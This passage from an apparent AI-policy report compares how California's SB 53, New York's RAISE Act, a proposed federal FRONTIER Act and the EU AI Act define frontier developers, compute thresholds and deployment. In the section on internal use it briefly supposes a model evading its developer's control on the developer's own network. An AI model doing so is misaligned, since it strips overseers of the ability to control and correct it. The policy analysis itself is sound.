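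All three tiers apply only to companies past the 10^26 threshold, and each higher tier includes the duties of the lower ones. Representative Scott Franklin, a Florida Republican who co-sponsored the bill, defended the tiers by saying that "not every AI developer should be regulated the same way" (quoted in Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026).

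An auditor checks whether a large developer has followed its own safety framework. In the assessment, a very large developer's licensed verifier judges whether the framework and safeguards are good enough. Under the bill, they are good enough if they make a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. The verifier reports to the developer and the government at least every six months. The developer then has 14 days to explain to the verifier how it will correct any weaknesses.

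Unlike the state laws, the bill would allow fines in every tier, up to $1 million per violation for each day it continues. A small frontier developer could therefore be fined for skipping its transparency report.

The revenue figures are low for companies of this kind. Revenue of $50 million over three years averages less than $17 million a year, while California's threshold is $500 million in a single year. Spending will usually decide a company's tier, and the summary from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan describes the tiers as "keyed to" spending. The spending total includes training, modification, security and evaluation, by both the company and its affiliates. A company cannot reduce it by spreading the cost over several years in its accounts. Because security and evaluation count, a developer just short of $1 billion could enter the middle tier by testing its models more thoroughly.

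Each company's position would be recalculated monthly. The Commerce Department's new under secretary for AI security could raise the compute, revenue and spending thresholds but not lower them. If better methods let smaller companies build dangerous models cheaply, only Congress could extend the heavier duties to those companies.

### Three invented developers

A laboratory has spent $3 billion on AI development in three years, $1.8 billion of it last year. It has trained one model with 3 × 10^26 operations, using $200 million of compute. It plans to sell nothing until it has built something much stronger, and its revenue over the three years is $5 million. No larger company controls it.

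A profitable retailer earns $200 billion a year. It has trained one frontier model to help its customers and staff, using 1.2 × 10^26 operations and $80 million in compute. It spends $600 million on AI development over three years.

A small software firm with $15 million in yearly revenue might spend $6 million on compute to distill another company's frontier model into a cheaper one. At the prices Heim and Koessler assumed in 2024, $6 million would buy less than 10^25 operations.

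| | Laboratory | Retailer | Software firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Basic duties | Basic and heavier duties | None |
| RAISE Act, original | Full duties | None | None |
| RAISE Act, replacement | Basic duties | Basic and heavier duties | None |
| FRONTIER Act | Lowest tier | Lowest tier | None |
| Ball and Ramakrishnan's $1 billion sample test | Covered | Not covered | Not covered |

The laboratory is the most worrying case. It is the only one of the three trying to advance the frontier, yet California regulates it more lightly than the retailer. The FRONTIER Act would only put the two in the same tier. The laboratory's $3 billion in spending is three times the bill's spending threshold for a large developer, but the bill also requires revenue that the laboratory lacks, so it would need neither a safety framework nor an audit. If a conglomerate bought control of the laboratory, the conglomerate's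 revenue would count and the laboratory would take on the heavier duties, even if its research and the dangers of that research were unchanged.

Replacing "and" with "or" in the federal test would put the laboratory in the top tier, but it would also put the retailer there on revenue alone. A test of AI spending alone works better here because it would make the laboratory a large developer and leave the retailer with the basic duties, which is close to the result Ball and Ramakrishnan want.

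The software firm has no obligations under any of the texts. Under New York's original act, its product would have been a frontier model if the parent model met the first test, but the firm was far too small to be a large developer. If the firm fine-tuned the parent model's weights instead, the California and New York laws would still not cover it, because it would not have used enough compute itself. The FRONTIER Act is less explicit, so a regulator could argue slightly more easily that the firm was covered.

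### Small and foreign developers

The California Chamber of Commerce, the Computer & Communications Industry Association and TechNet criticized SB 53's reliance on revenue. In a letter quoted by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, they wrote that the bill should focus on "model risk, not developer size". Their example was DeepSeek, a Chinese company that built highly capable models despite being far smaller than its American rivals. The letter also cited Bommasani and colleagues' warning that general size thresholds can miss important small developers while covering big companies in other industries that are only exploring AI.

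The letter overstated the exclusion, since smaller developers above the compute threshold have basic duties under SB 53. But the letter is right that a small company could release a dangerous model without having to publish a safety framework or the results of any risk assessment. Anthropic supported the bill partly because it spared smaller companies, which Anthropic considered less likely to develop powerful models. Even if they are less likely to on average, a single small company that does develop one could cause a catastrophe.

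Bommasani and colleagues warned mainly about ordinary business measures that ignore the specifics of AI. Their warning is therefore a stronger objection to California's revenue test than to a test of AI spending, as the example of the retailer shows.

Being based abroad does not exempt a developer. New York's law applies to any frontier model developed, deployed or operating even partly in the state. But American officials may have little access to a foreign company's accounts, and a company that gives its models away may have little revenue. Checking a foreign developer's size could therefore be as hard as checking its training compute.

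Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that rules based on developer size would be inadequate if dangerous abilities spread to many developers behind the frontier, but argue that the largest developers would still create risks of their own and need separate supervision. They admit they have no very good answer for the other developers. Strict limits on who may possess a powerful model could threaten personal liberty and might fail without international agreement, so they put more hope in strengthening critical infrastructure against attack.

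Size rules can also apply alongside rules for models. In SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act, however, a developer's size matters only after it has passed the compute threshold. An efficient model from a small company can fall below both the size and compute thresholds, and a developer with enormous research spending but no model above 10^26 also has no obligations. To close both gaps, a law would need to cover companies that spend heavily on AI, whatever they have trained so far, and, separately, any developer whose model shows clearly dangerous abilities. Ball and Ramakrishnan consider the second rule reasonable, but they want legislators to draft it cautiously while experts still disagree about how to recognize such abilities.

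## Does training compute still identify the most capable models?

SB 53, the FRONTIER Act and the EU AI Act all rely on compute thresholds, so whether they cover the models worth regulating depends largely on how well training compute identifies those models.

A compute threshold can miss a dangerous model that took little compute to train, or cover an ordinary model that took a lot. A lower threshold misses fewer dangerous models but covers more ordinary ones.

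### The largest models and the best ones

Each numbered GPT model used to take roughly 100 times the compute of the one before. GPT-5 broke the pattern in August 2025. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) concludes that GPT-5 very likely took less compute than GPT-4.5, released six months earlier, yet outperformed it on useful tasks such as coding and search. On the old trend, GPT-5 would have needed about 10^27 operations, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*

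Epoch AI attributes the change to reinforcement learning. Until about September 2024, most developers used around 100 times more compute for pre-training than for everything that followed. The methods behind reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering, then made later training far more productive. Epoch AI roughly estimates that these methods let a developer reach the same performance with about a tenth of the pre-training, though the saving varies by benchmark. For example, if a model once needed $200 million of pre-training and $2 million of later training, a developer could now match it by spending $20 million on pre-training and $2 million on the new methods.

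California and the EU both count this later training, but the total still falls because the developer needs so much less pre-training.

It is unclear whether GPT-5, the best model available when it came out, would have met California's definition of a frontier model. Epoch AI puts GPT-4.5 at 6.4 × 10^25 operations, which would leave GPT-5 below the threshold of 10^26 as well. But Epoch AI estimated that figure from GPT-4.5's benchmark scores, which were weak for such an expensive model. In a later article, Epoch AI expects GPT-4.5 to have cost only slightly less to train than xAI's Grok 4, at around $500 million, which suggests that GPT-4.5 used more compute than the first estimate.

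Grok 4 had the largest training run Epoch AI knows of, at about 5 × 10^26 operations. GPT-5 took less compute but scores slightly higher on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score (150.0 against 147.4). Across the field, most state-of-the-art models released in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times its training compute, even though the largest training runs grew about fivefold a year, or more than fiftyfold over the period.

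These figures cover only the final training run. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's spending on research and development compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025, so GPT-5 probably took more compute to develop than GPT-4.5 once experiments are included. The legal thresholds exclude most of those experiments. A spending test like the one Ball and Ramakrishnan propose would have captured this increase, even though the compute for the final training run of OpenAI's flagship model fell.

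Epoch AI expected the fall in training compute to be temporary. Compute for reasoning training was growing about tenfold every four months and would soon make up a large share of the total, so further gains would again require more compute overall. Epoch predicted that GPT-6 would probably use more compute than GPT-4.5. OpenAI has since released GPT-6, but the model's better performance doesn't prove that it used more compute, because GPT-5 also performed better despite using less.

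### How much compute strong open models need

Developers of open-weight models often publish the figures needed to estimate training compute. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), a technical report by the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes two sparse models. The larger, V4-Pro, uses 49 billion parameters for each token and was trained on 33 trillion tokens. The smaller, V4-Flash, uses 13 billion and was trained on 32 trillion. DeepSeek says V4-Pro is three to six months behind the best closed models in reasoning.

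Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in July 2026, is larger. It uses 104 billion of its 2.8 trillion parameters for each token, according to *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026), a paper on model architecture. Early assessments put K3 level with Anthropic's Opus 4.8 but below its Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, as reported in The Decoder's *Just like Deepseek, China's Kimi K3 is forcing Western AI labs*

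The compute figures in the table assume six operations per active parameter per token. The figure for K3 also assumes that Moonshot used as many training tokens as DeepSeek did for V4-Pro.

| Model | Estimated pre-training compute | Share of the EU's 10^25 | Share of California's 10^26 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 2.5 × 10^24 | 25% | 2.5% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 9.7 × 10^24 | 97% | 10% |
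| Kimi K3, if trained on 33 trillion tokens | 2.1 × 10^25 | 206% | 21% |

V4-Pro is so close to the EU's threshold that its later training could easily have pushed it over. K3 would have passed that threshold after 16 trillion tokens, but it would have needed 160 trillion to reach California's through pre-training alone, nearly five times as many as DeepSeek used for V4-Pro. A very large amount of reinforcement learning could make up part of the difference, but K3, one of the strongest open models of mid-2026, was most likely not a frontier model under California law.

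The compute needed to reach a given level of performance is also falling quickly. By September, *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) described a new base model that matched V4-Pro's overall performance while using 8 or 16 billion parameters per token instead of 49 billion. Each training token therefore took at most a third as much compute. Unless DeepSeek trained the new model on more than three times as many tokens, the model matched V4-Pro with less total training compute. According to Tom's Hardware, Moonshot claims that K3's design uses compute about 2.5 times as efficiently as Kimi K2's.

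Chinese developers had a strong reason to economize because US export controls restrict their access to advanced chips. "We knew we didn't have the luxury to simply scale up compute," Moonshot's president, Yutong Zhang, said earlier this year, as quoted in Fortune (2026). Days before K3 appeared, SemiAnalysis had called Chinese laboratories too short of compute to truly reach the frontier. Its founder, Dylan Patel, later credited Moonshot's small team with making up for much of the shortage through research on reinforcement learning, model design and data. He also noted that Chinese companies can easily rent chips abroad, so outsiders should not assume that they have little compute just because they can't import the chips.

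### What distillation adds

American companies often attribute cheap, capable models to distillation, which means training a model on another model's outputs. Anthropic has accused Moonshot and other Chinese laboratories of using millions of exchanges with advanced American models as training data, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). The EU's method does not count the compute that produced the American models toward the new model's total, and New York has deleted the clause that would have covered some distilled models.

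Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) estimates, with little confidence, that distillation can cut the compute needed for a broad range of abilities by a factor of several, but probably not ten. The evidence includes smaller models trained on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from early 2025 that uses 37 billion parameters per token. A version with 7 billion parameters scored 92.8% on the mathematics benchmark MATH, close to R1's 97.3%, but only 49.1% on the hard science questions of GPQA, where R1 scored 71.5%. A version with 1.5 billion parameters scored 33.8% on GPQA.

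A small model distilled from a larger one can keep one skill almost intact while losing much of the larger model's breadth. Epoch AI expects far larger compute savings for a developer that cares only about narrow abilities. This is a bigger problem for safety law than the broad averages suggest, because SB 53's catastrophic risks involve particular skills, such as cyberattack and weapons design, and a model could have one of them without being close to the frontier in general.

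Distillation does not explain everything, though. Michiel Bakker, a researcher at MIT and Google DeepMind, thought K3's results seemed impossible to explain by distillation alone. Epoch AI argues that broad reasoning ability usually requires large-scale reinforcement learning. Training R1 took about 4 × 10^24 operations, compared with a speculative estimate of 4 × 10^25 for OpenAI's o1, the first reasoning model. Epoch AI treats this as a case of a developer reproducing a rival's innovation with less compute.

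### Compute spent when a model runs

A trained model can often do better if it has more time to work on a problem. It can write a longer chain of reasoning, or make several attempts and choose among them. Companies also build agents by giving a model tools, memory and instructions to keep working. All of this uses inference compute, which does not count toward the training total, except under the EU's rules when the output becomes training data.

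Extra thinking time helps a model use what it has learned, but it cannot easily supply facts that a small model never stored. At its maximum reasoning effort, DeepSeek's V4-Flash performs about as well as GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.0 Pro on reasoning tasks, though its pre-training used only about an eighth of the compute Epoch AI estimates for the original GPT-4. It remains weaker than DeepSeek's V4-Pro on factual knowledge and on the most complex agent tasks.

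Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, finds that none of the EU threshold, the revoked American order and Britain's emerging approach addresses inference. State laws do not count it either. A threshold for inference would be hard to write, because a training run's total compute is fixed when training ends, whereas running the same weights can take a few seconds of computation for one customer and a week for another. The customer controls the budget and often the tools, and may have no connection with the developer.

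Ansari surveys 20 ways to monitor, verify or restrict the use of models while they run. The technology for 15 of them is in commercial use, but none would be adequate against a capable state that ran a model itself. Users who fine-tune a model can also remove restrictions built into its weights. Monitoring individual requests raises privacy concerns, unlike counting the operations in a training run.

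Capability tests avoid much of the difficulty if testers give the model plenty of inference compute and good tools. A law can then cover models based on what they achieve, without setting a separate threshold for inference compute.

### How many models the thresholds catch

Epoch AI lists 33 large models trained with at least 10^25 operations. They come from 12 developers, including OpenAI, Google and the Saudi oil company Aramco. Another 22 models are probably below that threshold, but Epoch AI cannot confidently exclude them. Only two of the 33 have estimates above 10^26: Grok-3, at 4.6 × 10^26, and Claude Opus 4, at a speculative 1.5 × 10^26.

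The list stops around May 2025, before GPT-5 and Grok 4, so it understates today's totals. It also counts a base model and the versions built on it as one model.

Eight of the 33 have no numerical estimate. For many others, Epoch AI inferred compute from benchmark scores. When tested on models with known totals, this method was off by an average factor of 2.2. For example, it estimated Qwen-2.5 72B at 1.5 × 10^25, above the EU's threshold, when the true figure was 7.9 × 10^24, below it. The inferred figures also can't show that compute predicts ability, because Epoch AI assumed such a relationship to calculate them.

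Two forecasts projected a steep rise in the number of models above compute thresholds. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) covered models above the EU's threshold. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) covered models above 10^26 FLOP, but counted only notable ones, such as those that set records or are widely used.

| Forecast | Threshold | Date | Expected number |
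|---|---|---|---|
| Kumar and Manning | 10^25 | End of 2028 | 103 to 306 |
| Epoch AI | 10^26 | 2026 | About 10 |
| Epoch AI | 10^26 | Start of 2027 | About 30; 10 to 80 across scenarios |
| Epoch AI | 10^26 | 2030 | 235; 61 to 528 across scenarios |

Developers would have to add about 20 models a year to the mid-2025 total of 33 to reach the low end of Kumar and Manning's range, and nearly 80 a year to reach the high end. The comparison is loose because Epoch AI's list includes video generators and merges related versions. Bertuzzi reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (April 2026) that tens of models were likely to pass the EU's threshold within months. If that was right, the low end of the range is already too low.

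By July 2025, Epoch AI knew of three models, including Grok 4, that had been trained with at least 10^26 operations. It also made a forecast for the start of 2027. That date is close, but checking the forecast would require figures that many leading companies no longer publish.

The number of models above a compute threshold grows over time, but not all of them remain among the best. None of the language models on Epoch AI's list would now pass a test that required a model to be within a year of the leaders. The EU still presumes that these models have "high-impact capabilities", which the AI Act defines by comparison with the most advanced models. By that definition, the presumption is wrong for most of them. Some may still be dangerous, but the regulator's staff will have to divide their attention among many routine models.

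### Is a first filter good enough?

The main objections are older than most of this evidence. In a 2024 paper, Sara Hooker called compute thresholds shortsighted. According to Ansari, Hooker argued that they don't account for improvements made when a model runs and that they rely on a stable link between compute and risk that the evidence does not support. Ansari goes further, arguing that training compute no longer determines capability at the frontier. Other critics want to replace the single number with a weighted set of measures.

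Defenders of compute thresholds can accept nearly all of this, since Heim and Koessler wanted compute only as a first filter. Ansari similarly calls thresholds necessary but not sufficient. Other researchers Ansari cites would keep thresholds and add capability tests and monitoring after release.

This defense works better for harmless models that the filter catches, since testing can clear them, than for dangerous models that it misses, since nobody has to test those. The threshold for a first filter should therefore be low enough that very few dangerous models fall below it, even if many harmless ones fall above it.

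On the estimates above, the EU's threshold still identifies the most capable models fairly well. V4-Pro is borderline and K3 is probably over it. California's threshold works much less well, since it probably misses K3 and may have missed GPT-5. A company whose model is missed may still be a frontier developer because of another model it has trained, but it does not have to publish a transparency report on the model below the threshold.

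Lowering California's threshold would help, but no single compute threshold can separate these models by capability. Alibaba's Qwen-2, from 2024, took about 3.0 × 10^24 operations to train, slightly more than the estimate for the far more capable V4-Flash, so any threshold low enough to catch V4-Flash would also catch Qwen-2. Likewise, any threshold low enough to catch V4-Pro would also catch the original GPT-4. Adjusting compute for better algorithms, as Anthropic's 2024 policy did, could separate them in principle, but a regulator would have to decide how much newer algorithms improve on older ones, and estimates of that vary by benchmark.

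Compute identifies the leading companies better than it identifies the most capable models. Epoch AI found in April 2026 that compute was still the biggest factor in which companies could compete at the frontier. In 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. According to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), the four-month average lag of open-weight models grew slightly between October 2025 and June 2026, though K3 narrowed the gap in July. Efficient methods let followers match earlier leading models at lower cost, but the leaders use the same methods with larger budgets.

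The importance of missing a capable model depends on how much a four-month delay matters to the regulator. Regulators can mostly rely on training compute to learn of a new ability when it first appears, because the richest companies usually get there first. But they can't rely on it to keep the ability from spreading, because Epoch AI expects frontier abilities to become widely available in less than a year.

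### The EU's power to change its threshold

The European Commission can raise or lower the 10^25 figure by delegated act, a kind of secondary legislation that takes effect unless the European Parliament or the Council objects. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* points out that the AI Act contains no formula for adjusting the figure automatically.

Bertuzzi reported that by April 2026, experts and EU governments had urged the Commission to update the 10^25 threshold, but it had not committed to doing so. The threshold reflected the technology of late 2023, and the Commission was due to start enforcing the rules in August. Bertuzzi described the dispute as a conflict between keeping up with the market and giving companies predictable law. Developers plan large training runs months ahead, so a threshold that changes often could alter a model's status during training. The 10^25 threshold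 was still in force in September, when Ansari's paper appeared.

The Commission has technical advice from the Joint Research Centre, which published six studies in October 2025, according to MLex's *EU publishes studies on AI models' capabilities, categorization, risk evaluation* (2025). The studies covered compute thresholds, safety benchmarks, changes in a model's behavior and the number of people it reaches, among other subjects. The benchmark method by Hobbhahn and colleagues is part of the same effort and could supplement compute instead of just adjusting the threshold.

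*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* summarizes a proposal by Erben and colleagues to raise the threshold to 10^26 and review it periodically. The higher threshold would remove the presumption from 23 of the 25 models with numerical estimates on Epoch AI's list. This would greatly reduce the false alarms, but the EU would then have the same problem as California with efficient models such as K3.

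The European Commission could use its power to designate individual models to cover capable ones that fall below the compute threshold. Providers can contest the presumption that a model above the threshold is highly capable, which can release ordinary models. Pinsent Masons, a law firm, describes this route as exceptional. These procedures can correct both errors without moving the threshold, but they are slow.

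### California's annual review

The California Department of Technology must send its first recommendations to the legislature by January 1, 2027. It must separately consider whether the definitions of frontier model, frontier developer and large frontier developer still fit. The department accepted comments until June 1, 2026, and said it would publish them with the commenters' names. The State of California's register of agency reports, *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*, lists due dates every January through 2039.

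California Business and Professions Code section 22757.14 favors definitions that can be applied early, are simple to apply, and can be verified by outsiders. Training compute does well on the first two criteria but is less easy for outsiders to verify.

The department must also consider standards elsewhere and align its recommendation with any definition in a federal law or regulation, to the extent that this suits the purposes of SB 53. The classified test under Executive Order 14409 is a poor candidate because the order is neither a statute nor a regulation, and outsiders cannot verify a secret threshold.

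The stated goal is a definition that covers models "at the frontier of artificial intelligence development". That could easily lead the department to recommend a higher threshold as ordinary models pass 10^26. The goal less clearly covers a cheap model several months behind the leaders, even if that model is dangerous. The legislature has the final say and could lower the threshold, raise it or replace compute with another measure.

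### Raising but never lowering

The FRONTIER Act would let the under secretary for AI security raise the threshold, but not lower it, without new legislation. Under the House bill text, the under secretary would have to set each threshold at the level that best covers models and developers that present catastrophic risk and excludes those that do not. The under secretary would have to consider improvements in algorithms and hardware, training costs and inflation.

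Inflation and cheaper hardware are reasons to raise a fixed threshold, because they let more companies pass it. But better algorithms let developers build a dangerous model with less compute, which is a reason to lower it. The under secretary could act only on the reasons to raise it.

The bill requires a review at least every two years, and any change would take effect no sooner than 180 days after publication. At the recent growth rate of about fivefold a year, the largest training runs would become about 25 times bigger in two years. A regular schedule should still keep the number of ordinary models covered from growing unchecked. Neither the EU's open-ended power nor California's dependence on new legislation guarantees that.

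| Mechanism | Can it add missed models? | Can it release ordinary ones? |
|---|---|---|
| EU delegated act | Yes, by lowering the threshold | Yes, by raising it |
| EU decisions on individual models | Yes, by designation | Yes, if the provider rebuts the presumption |
| California's annual review | Only if the legislature acts | Only if the legislature acts |
| FRONTIER Act rulemaking | No | Yes, by raising the threshold |

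Of these, only the EU's power to designate individual models could add V4-Flash without adding Qwen-2. An American regulator would need a similar power, or a capability test alongside the compute threshold, to cover an efficient model without covering many older, weaker ones.

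## What counts as deployment

A developer does not have to publish a transparency report until it deploys a model, even if the model's training far exceeded every compute threshold. Deployment, or the term used in its place, has three meanings across legal texts and company policies. It can mean giving any outside party access to the model, releasing it to the public or to a market, or putting it to any real use, including the developer's own.

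The choice of definition can move the date of deployment by months. In a hypothetical case, a large American developer finishes training a model in January. In February, its staff use the model to write software for the company's own accounts department. An outside laboratory tests it in March, and a hospital chain in Ohio starts paying for access in April. The company opens the model to the American public in May and to European customers in July. Depending on the law or commitment, deployment happens in February, April, May or July.

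"Deploying" a model can also mean using one that someone else built. In the EU AI Act, a "deployer" is a person or organization that uses an AI system in its work, such as a bank with a chatbot, and is usually not the company that built the model. People in the United States also speak of a business "deploying" a model that it rents from someone else. According to Davis Wright Tremaine, a company that only deploys, hosts or builds on other developers' models is not a frontier developer under New York's law.

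### Access by any third party

Under the State of California's *California Senate Bill 53* (2025), to deploy is to "make a frontier model available to a third party" so that the third party can use, modify or copy it, or combine it with other software. Each part of the definition matters:

- "Make available" requires only that the outsider can use the model. The developer has deployed it even if nobody has sent a request yet, and it makes no difference whether anyone pays. A thief who steals the weights has a copy that the developer never made available, so a theft is not a deployment.
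- "A frontier model" limits the term to models above 10^26 operations. A company that sells a smaller model to millions of people has not deployed anything in this sense.
- "A third party" is singular, and the act sets no minimum number of users. The third party does not have to be in California. Employees are clearly not third parties, but contractors and sister companies are harder to place, because the act leaves the term undefined. It does define "affiliate", but uses that word only to add up a developer's revenue.
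- "Use, modification, copying, or combination" are alternatives. A customer who sends requests through an API uses the model, one who fine-tunes it modifies it, one who downloads the weights copies it, and a software firm that builds it into a product combines it with other software. The developer can therefore deploy a model without ever letting the weights leave its own machines.

On this definition the developer in the example deploys its model in April, when the hospital chain gets access.

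The best argument for such a broad trigger is that once one outsider can use the model, the developer no longer chooses every task it performs. A single customer could cause the kind of disaster the act covers, or could lose its password to somebody who would. If the duty depended on the number of users, a developer could postpone its report by calling a launch private. A contract with a first customer also has a date that investigators can check. But the broad trigger burdens cautious companies, because a developer that wants to learn from one hospital chain before going further has to publish at that point, just as if it had launched nationwide.

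#### The exception for development and evaluation

California's definition excludes access that a developer gives a third party "for the primary purpose of developing or evaluating the frontier model", so the laboratory's tests in March do not count as deployment. Without this exception, a large developer would have to publish its transparency report by the time it gave outside evaluators access, even though the report must state to what extent those evaluators took part in assessing the model's risks.

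The word "primary" allows incidental use, so the laboratory could have the model help draft its test report. But the act does not define "evaluating". In ordinary English, the word covers both a laboratory that checks whether a model can design a pathogen and a business that tries the model for a month before deciding whether to buy it. The act also does not specify whose purpose matters when the developer wants feedback and the customer wants its work done, as is usual in a preview.

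The exception also covers only work on "the" frontier model, meaning the one the developer hands over. If the developer lends the model to a contractor who uses it to write training data for a different model, the contractor is not developing the model it was lent, so on a literal reading the loan is a deployment.

#### New York and Congress

The New York State Senate's amended RAISE Act repeats California's definition and its exception word for word. The U.S. House text of the FRONTIER Act adds that the developer must make the model available "in interstate or foreign commerce". This phrase ties the bill to Congress's power to regulate trade and would probably exclude very little.

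The bill differs more on secret deployments. If a developer gives a customer access under confidentiality obligations imposed for security or national security reasons, it can postpone the public transparency report until it first deploys the model without such obligations. It must still send the report to the under secretary for AI security by the time the confidential deployment begins. An intelligence agency could use a model for a year before the public learned anything about it. An ordinary business secret would not justify the delay. California lets a developer redact a report to protect national security or trade secrets, but gives it no comparable right to postpone the report.

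### Release to a market or to the public

The EU's rules for general-purpose models use the term "placing on the market" instead of "deployment". The AI Act, as quoted in the European Commission's guidelines, defines this as first making a model available on the Union market. Making it available means supplying it for distribution or use there "in the course of a commercial activity", whether paid or free.

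Supplying a model for free can still be a commercial activity. The Blue Guide, the European Commission's handbook on EU product rules, describes commercial activity as supply in a business-related context, which can include supply by a nonprofit. A company that offers a free chatbot to attract users is therefore engaged in commercial activity, while a doctoral student who sends a model to a friend at another university most likely is not.

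The Commission gives nine examples of placing a model on the market. In five, a developer first offers the model in the Union through a software library, an API, a public repository for direct download, a physical copy or a cloud computing service. In another, the developer copies the model onto a customer's own machines. Two more cover finished products, a chatbot on the web and a mobile app in an app store. In the last, a company uses the model only for its own internal work, but it could not supply its customers without that work, or the work affects the rights of people in the Union.

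The example of the customer's machines suggests that one European customer can be enough to place a model on the Union market. In this respect, "market" is closer to California's "third party" than to a public launch. The two tests differ mainly in geography. Making the model available to the hospital chain in Ohio triggers the Californian duty but not the European one, and the developer in the example places its model on the Union market only in July.

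A developer that sells its model only outside the EU can still be subject to the EU's rules. If an American software company builds the model into a product and sells that product in the EU, the Commission considers that the model has reached the Union market. The developer is then the provider, with all of a provider's duties, including documenting the model, unless it has excluded distribution and use of the model in the Union "in a clear and unequivocal way", for example in its license agreement. In that case, the software company becomes the provider.

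The EU's definition of a general-purpose AI model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. For the laboratory in March, this has much the same effect as a separate exception for outside testers, which the EU does not have.

Two other texts from 2023 come closer to treating deployment as a public launch. In the July White House commitments, companies promised to publish reports on significant new public releases of in-scope models. Under that wording, neither the hospital chain's contract nor a small update would require a report, and the relevant date in the example is May. China's interim measures on generative AI, in force since August 2023, apply to services offered to the public in mainland China. They exempt companies and research bodies that develop or use the technology without offering it to the domestic public.

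The case for imposing the full set of duties only at release is that members of the public depend on what the law makes developers publish. A hospital chain can refuse to sign a contract until it sees test results, but the public cannot negotiate. Harm from misuse also tends to grow with the number of users. If a small trial does not trigger the full duties, developers have a reason to start with one and fix faults before millions of people have access. Waiting until release also fits European product law, which authorities have long applied to goods such as toys and machinery.

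The argument is weakest for the rare, severe harms that frontier laws mainly address. Just one of a preview's 50 customers could misuse the model for a cyberattack, and the victims would not be parties to the contract.

### Any real use, including the developer's own

The broadest statutory definition, in the New York State Senate's 2025 text, never took effect. It defined "deploy" as "to use a frontier model" or to make it foreseeably available to one or more third parties. It made exceptions for training or developing the model, evaluating that model or other frontier models, and complying with federal or state law.

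Under this wording, the developer in the example deploys its model in February, when its staff start using it to write accounting software. The exceptions would have applied if the staff had only tested the model or used it to check the safety of another frontier model. Using it to produce training data for the next model would probably have counted as deployment, because the exception for development covered only development of the model being used.

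Before deploying a frontier model, a large developer would have had to publish a safety protocol, put appropriate safeguards in place, and record its tests in enough detail for others to repeat them. It could not have deployed the model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Because the definition of deployment included "use", these conditions would have applied even to internal use, such as by the company's own accountants. The 2026 amendments replaced the definition with California's.

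AI companies often use "deployment" broadly, to cover both "internal" and "external" deployment. Google DeepMind (2025) carries out safety case reviews, which are detailed analyses of how it has reduced a model's risks to a manageable level, before the external launch of any model that reaches a relevant critical capability level. In September 2025 it announced that it was extending these reviews to "large-scale internal deployments" of models with advanced abilities in machine-learning research, saying that such deployments can also pose risk.

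At the Critical threshold, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards during development, "irrespective of deployment plans", so the meaning of "deployment" no longer matters. For models with High cyberattack capability, the commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* concludes that large-scale internal deployment "probably" also calls for safeguards against the model acting on aims its developer did not intend. A careful outside reader could not be certain that it does, which is a drawback in a framework meant to tell the public what OpenAI will do.

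The argument for counting internal use is that several of the worst outcomes do not require a customer. A model can evade its developer's control while running on the developer's own network, where it may have more access and fewer restrictions than any customer would get. California's legislature evidently recognized such risks, because its definition of catastrophic risk covers a model's "development, storage, use, or deployment". If the rules apply only once outsiders can use a model, a company can also run its strongest model privately indefinitely without publishing anything about it.

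Development is hard to separate from internal use. An engineer who has a model fix its own training code is both developing and using it. If a law counted that as deployment, developers would have to write a public report before they knew what they had built. A law could reduce this problem by counting only large-scale internal use, the kind that Google DeepMind's extended reviews cover. SB 53 uses a similar phrase but keeps it separate from "deploy". It requires a large developer's framework to cover the decision to deploy a model "or use it extensively internally", but does not define "extensively".

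The EU falls between these positions. The ninth example in the European Commission's guidelines treats some internal use as placing on the market, as does its *General FAQ*. If the developer in the example had a team in Paris that used the model in February to screen job applicants, the model would affect the rights of people in the Union, and the European date could move from July to February. But the guidelines do not bind providers, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the act means. A provider could argue that a company that keeps a model to itself has not supplied it to anyone.

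### When an update counts as a new deployment

Developers change their models often, and most laws do not require a new report every time. California's SB 53 requires one when a developer deploys a new frontier model or "a substantially modified version of an existing frontier model". The law does not define "substantially modified", but it requires large developers to describe in their safety frameworks how they decide whether a modification is substantial. OpenAI (2026), for example, published a Frontier Governance Framework in May to explain how its practices align with California's law and the EU's code.

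This makes the test flexible and partly enforceable, because a large developer that ignores its own published framework risks a fine. But two competitors can write different tests and treat the same change differently. Smaller frontier developers do not need a framework, so they have to interpret the phrase without a published test.

The FRONTIER Act would define a "substantial modification" as a significant change in how a model "is deployed" that makes an assessment of catastrophic risk necessary. The bill's examples are releasing the model's weights, enabling a new way to fine-tune it and adding a new feature. The under secretary would have 180 days after enactment to set more detailed criteria.

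Two hypothetical updates show how much the tests differ. In the first, a developer spends three months on reinforcement learning that makes its model much better at hacking, then offers the new version through the same API at the same price. In the second, the developer publishes the model's weights without changing the model.

California's phrase fits the first update well, since the model itself has changed. It fits the second badly because the developer has modified nothing, although the developer's framework could still call for a report. The federal definition covers the second update, since it names the release of weights as an example, but the first update does not obviously change how the developer deploys the model. A regulator would have to call the extra skill a new feature or treat the new version as a new model. The definition is also hard to reconcile with the bill's own compute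 count, which lists fine-tuning and reinforcement learning alongside any "other substantial modification". Those change the weights rather than how the model is deployed. The under secretary's criteria would need to cover both kinds of change.

An update can also push a model already on sale past California's compute threshold, because later training counts toward the total. On the most natural reading, the updated model is a new frontier model, so the developer must publish a transparency report even if customers notice only a routine improvement.

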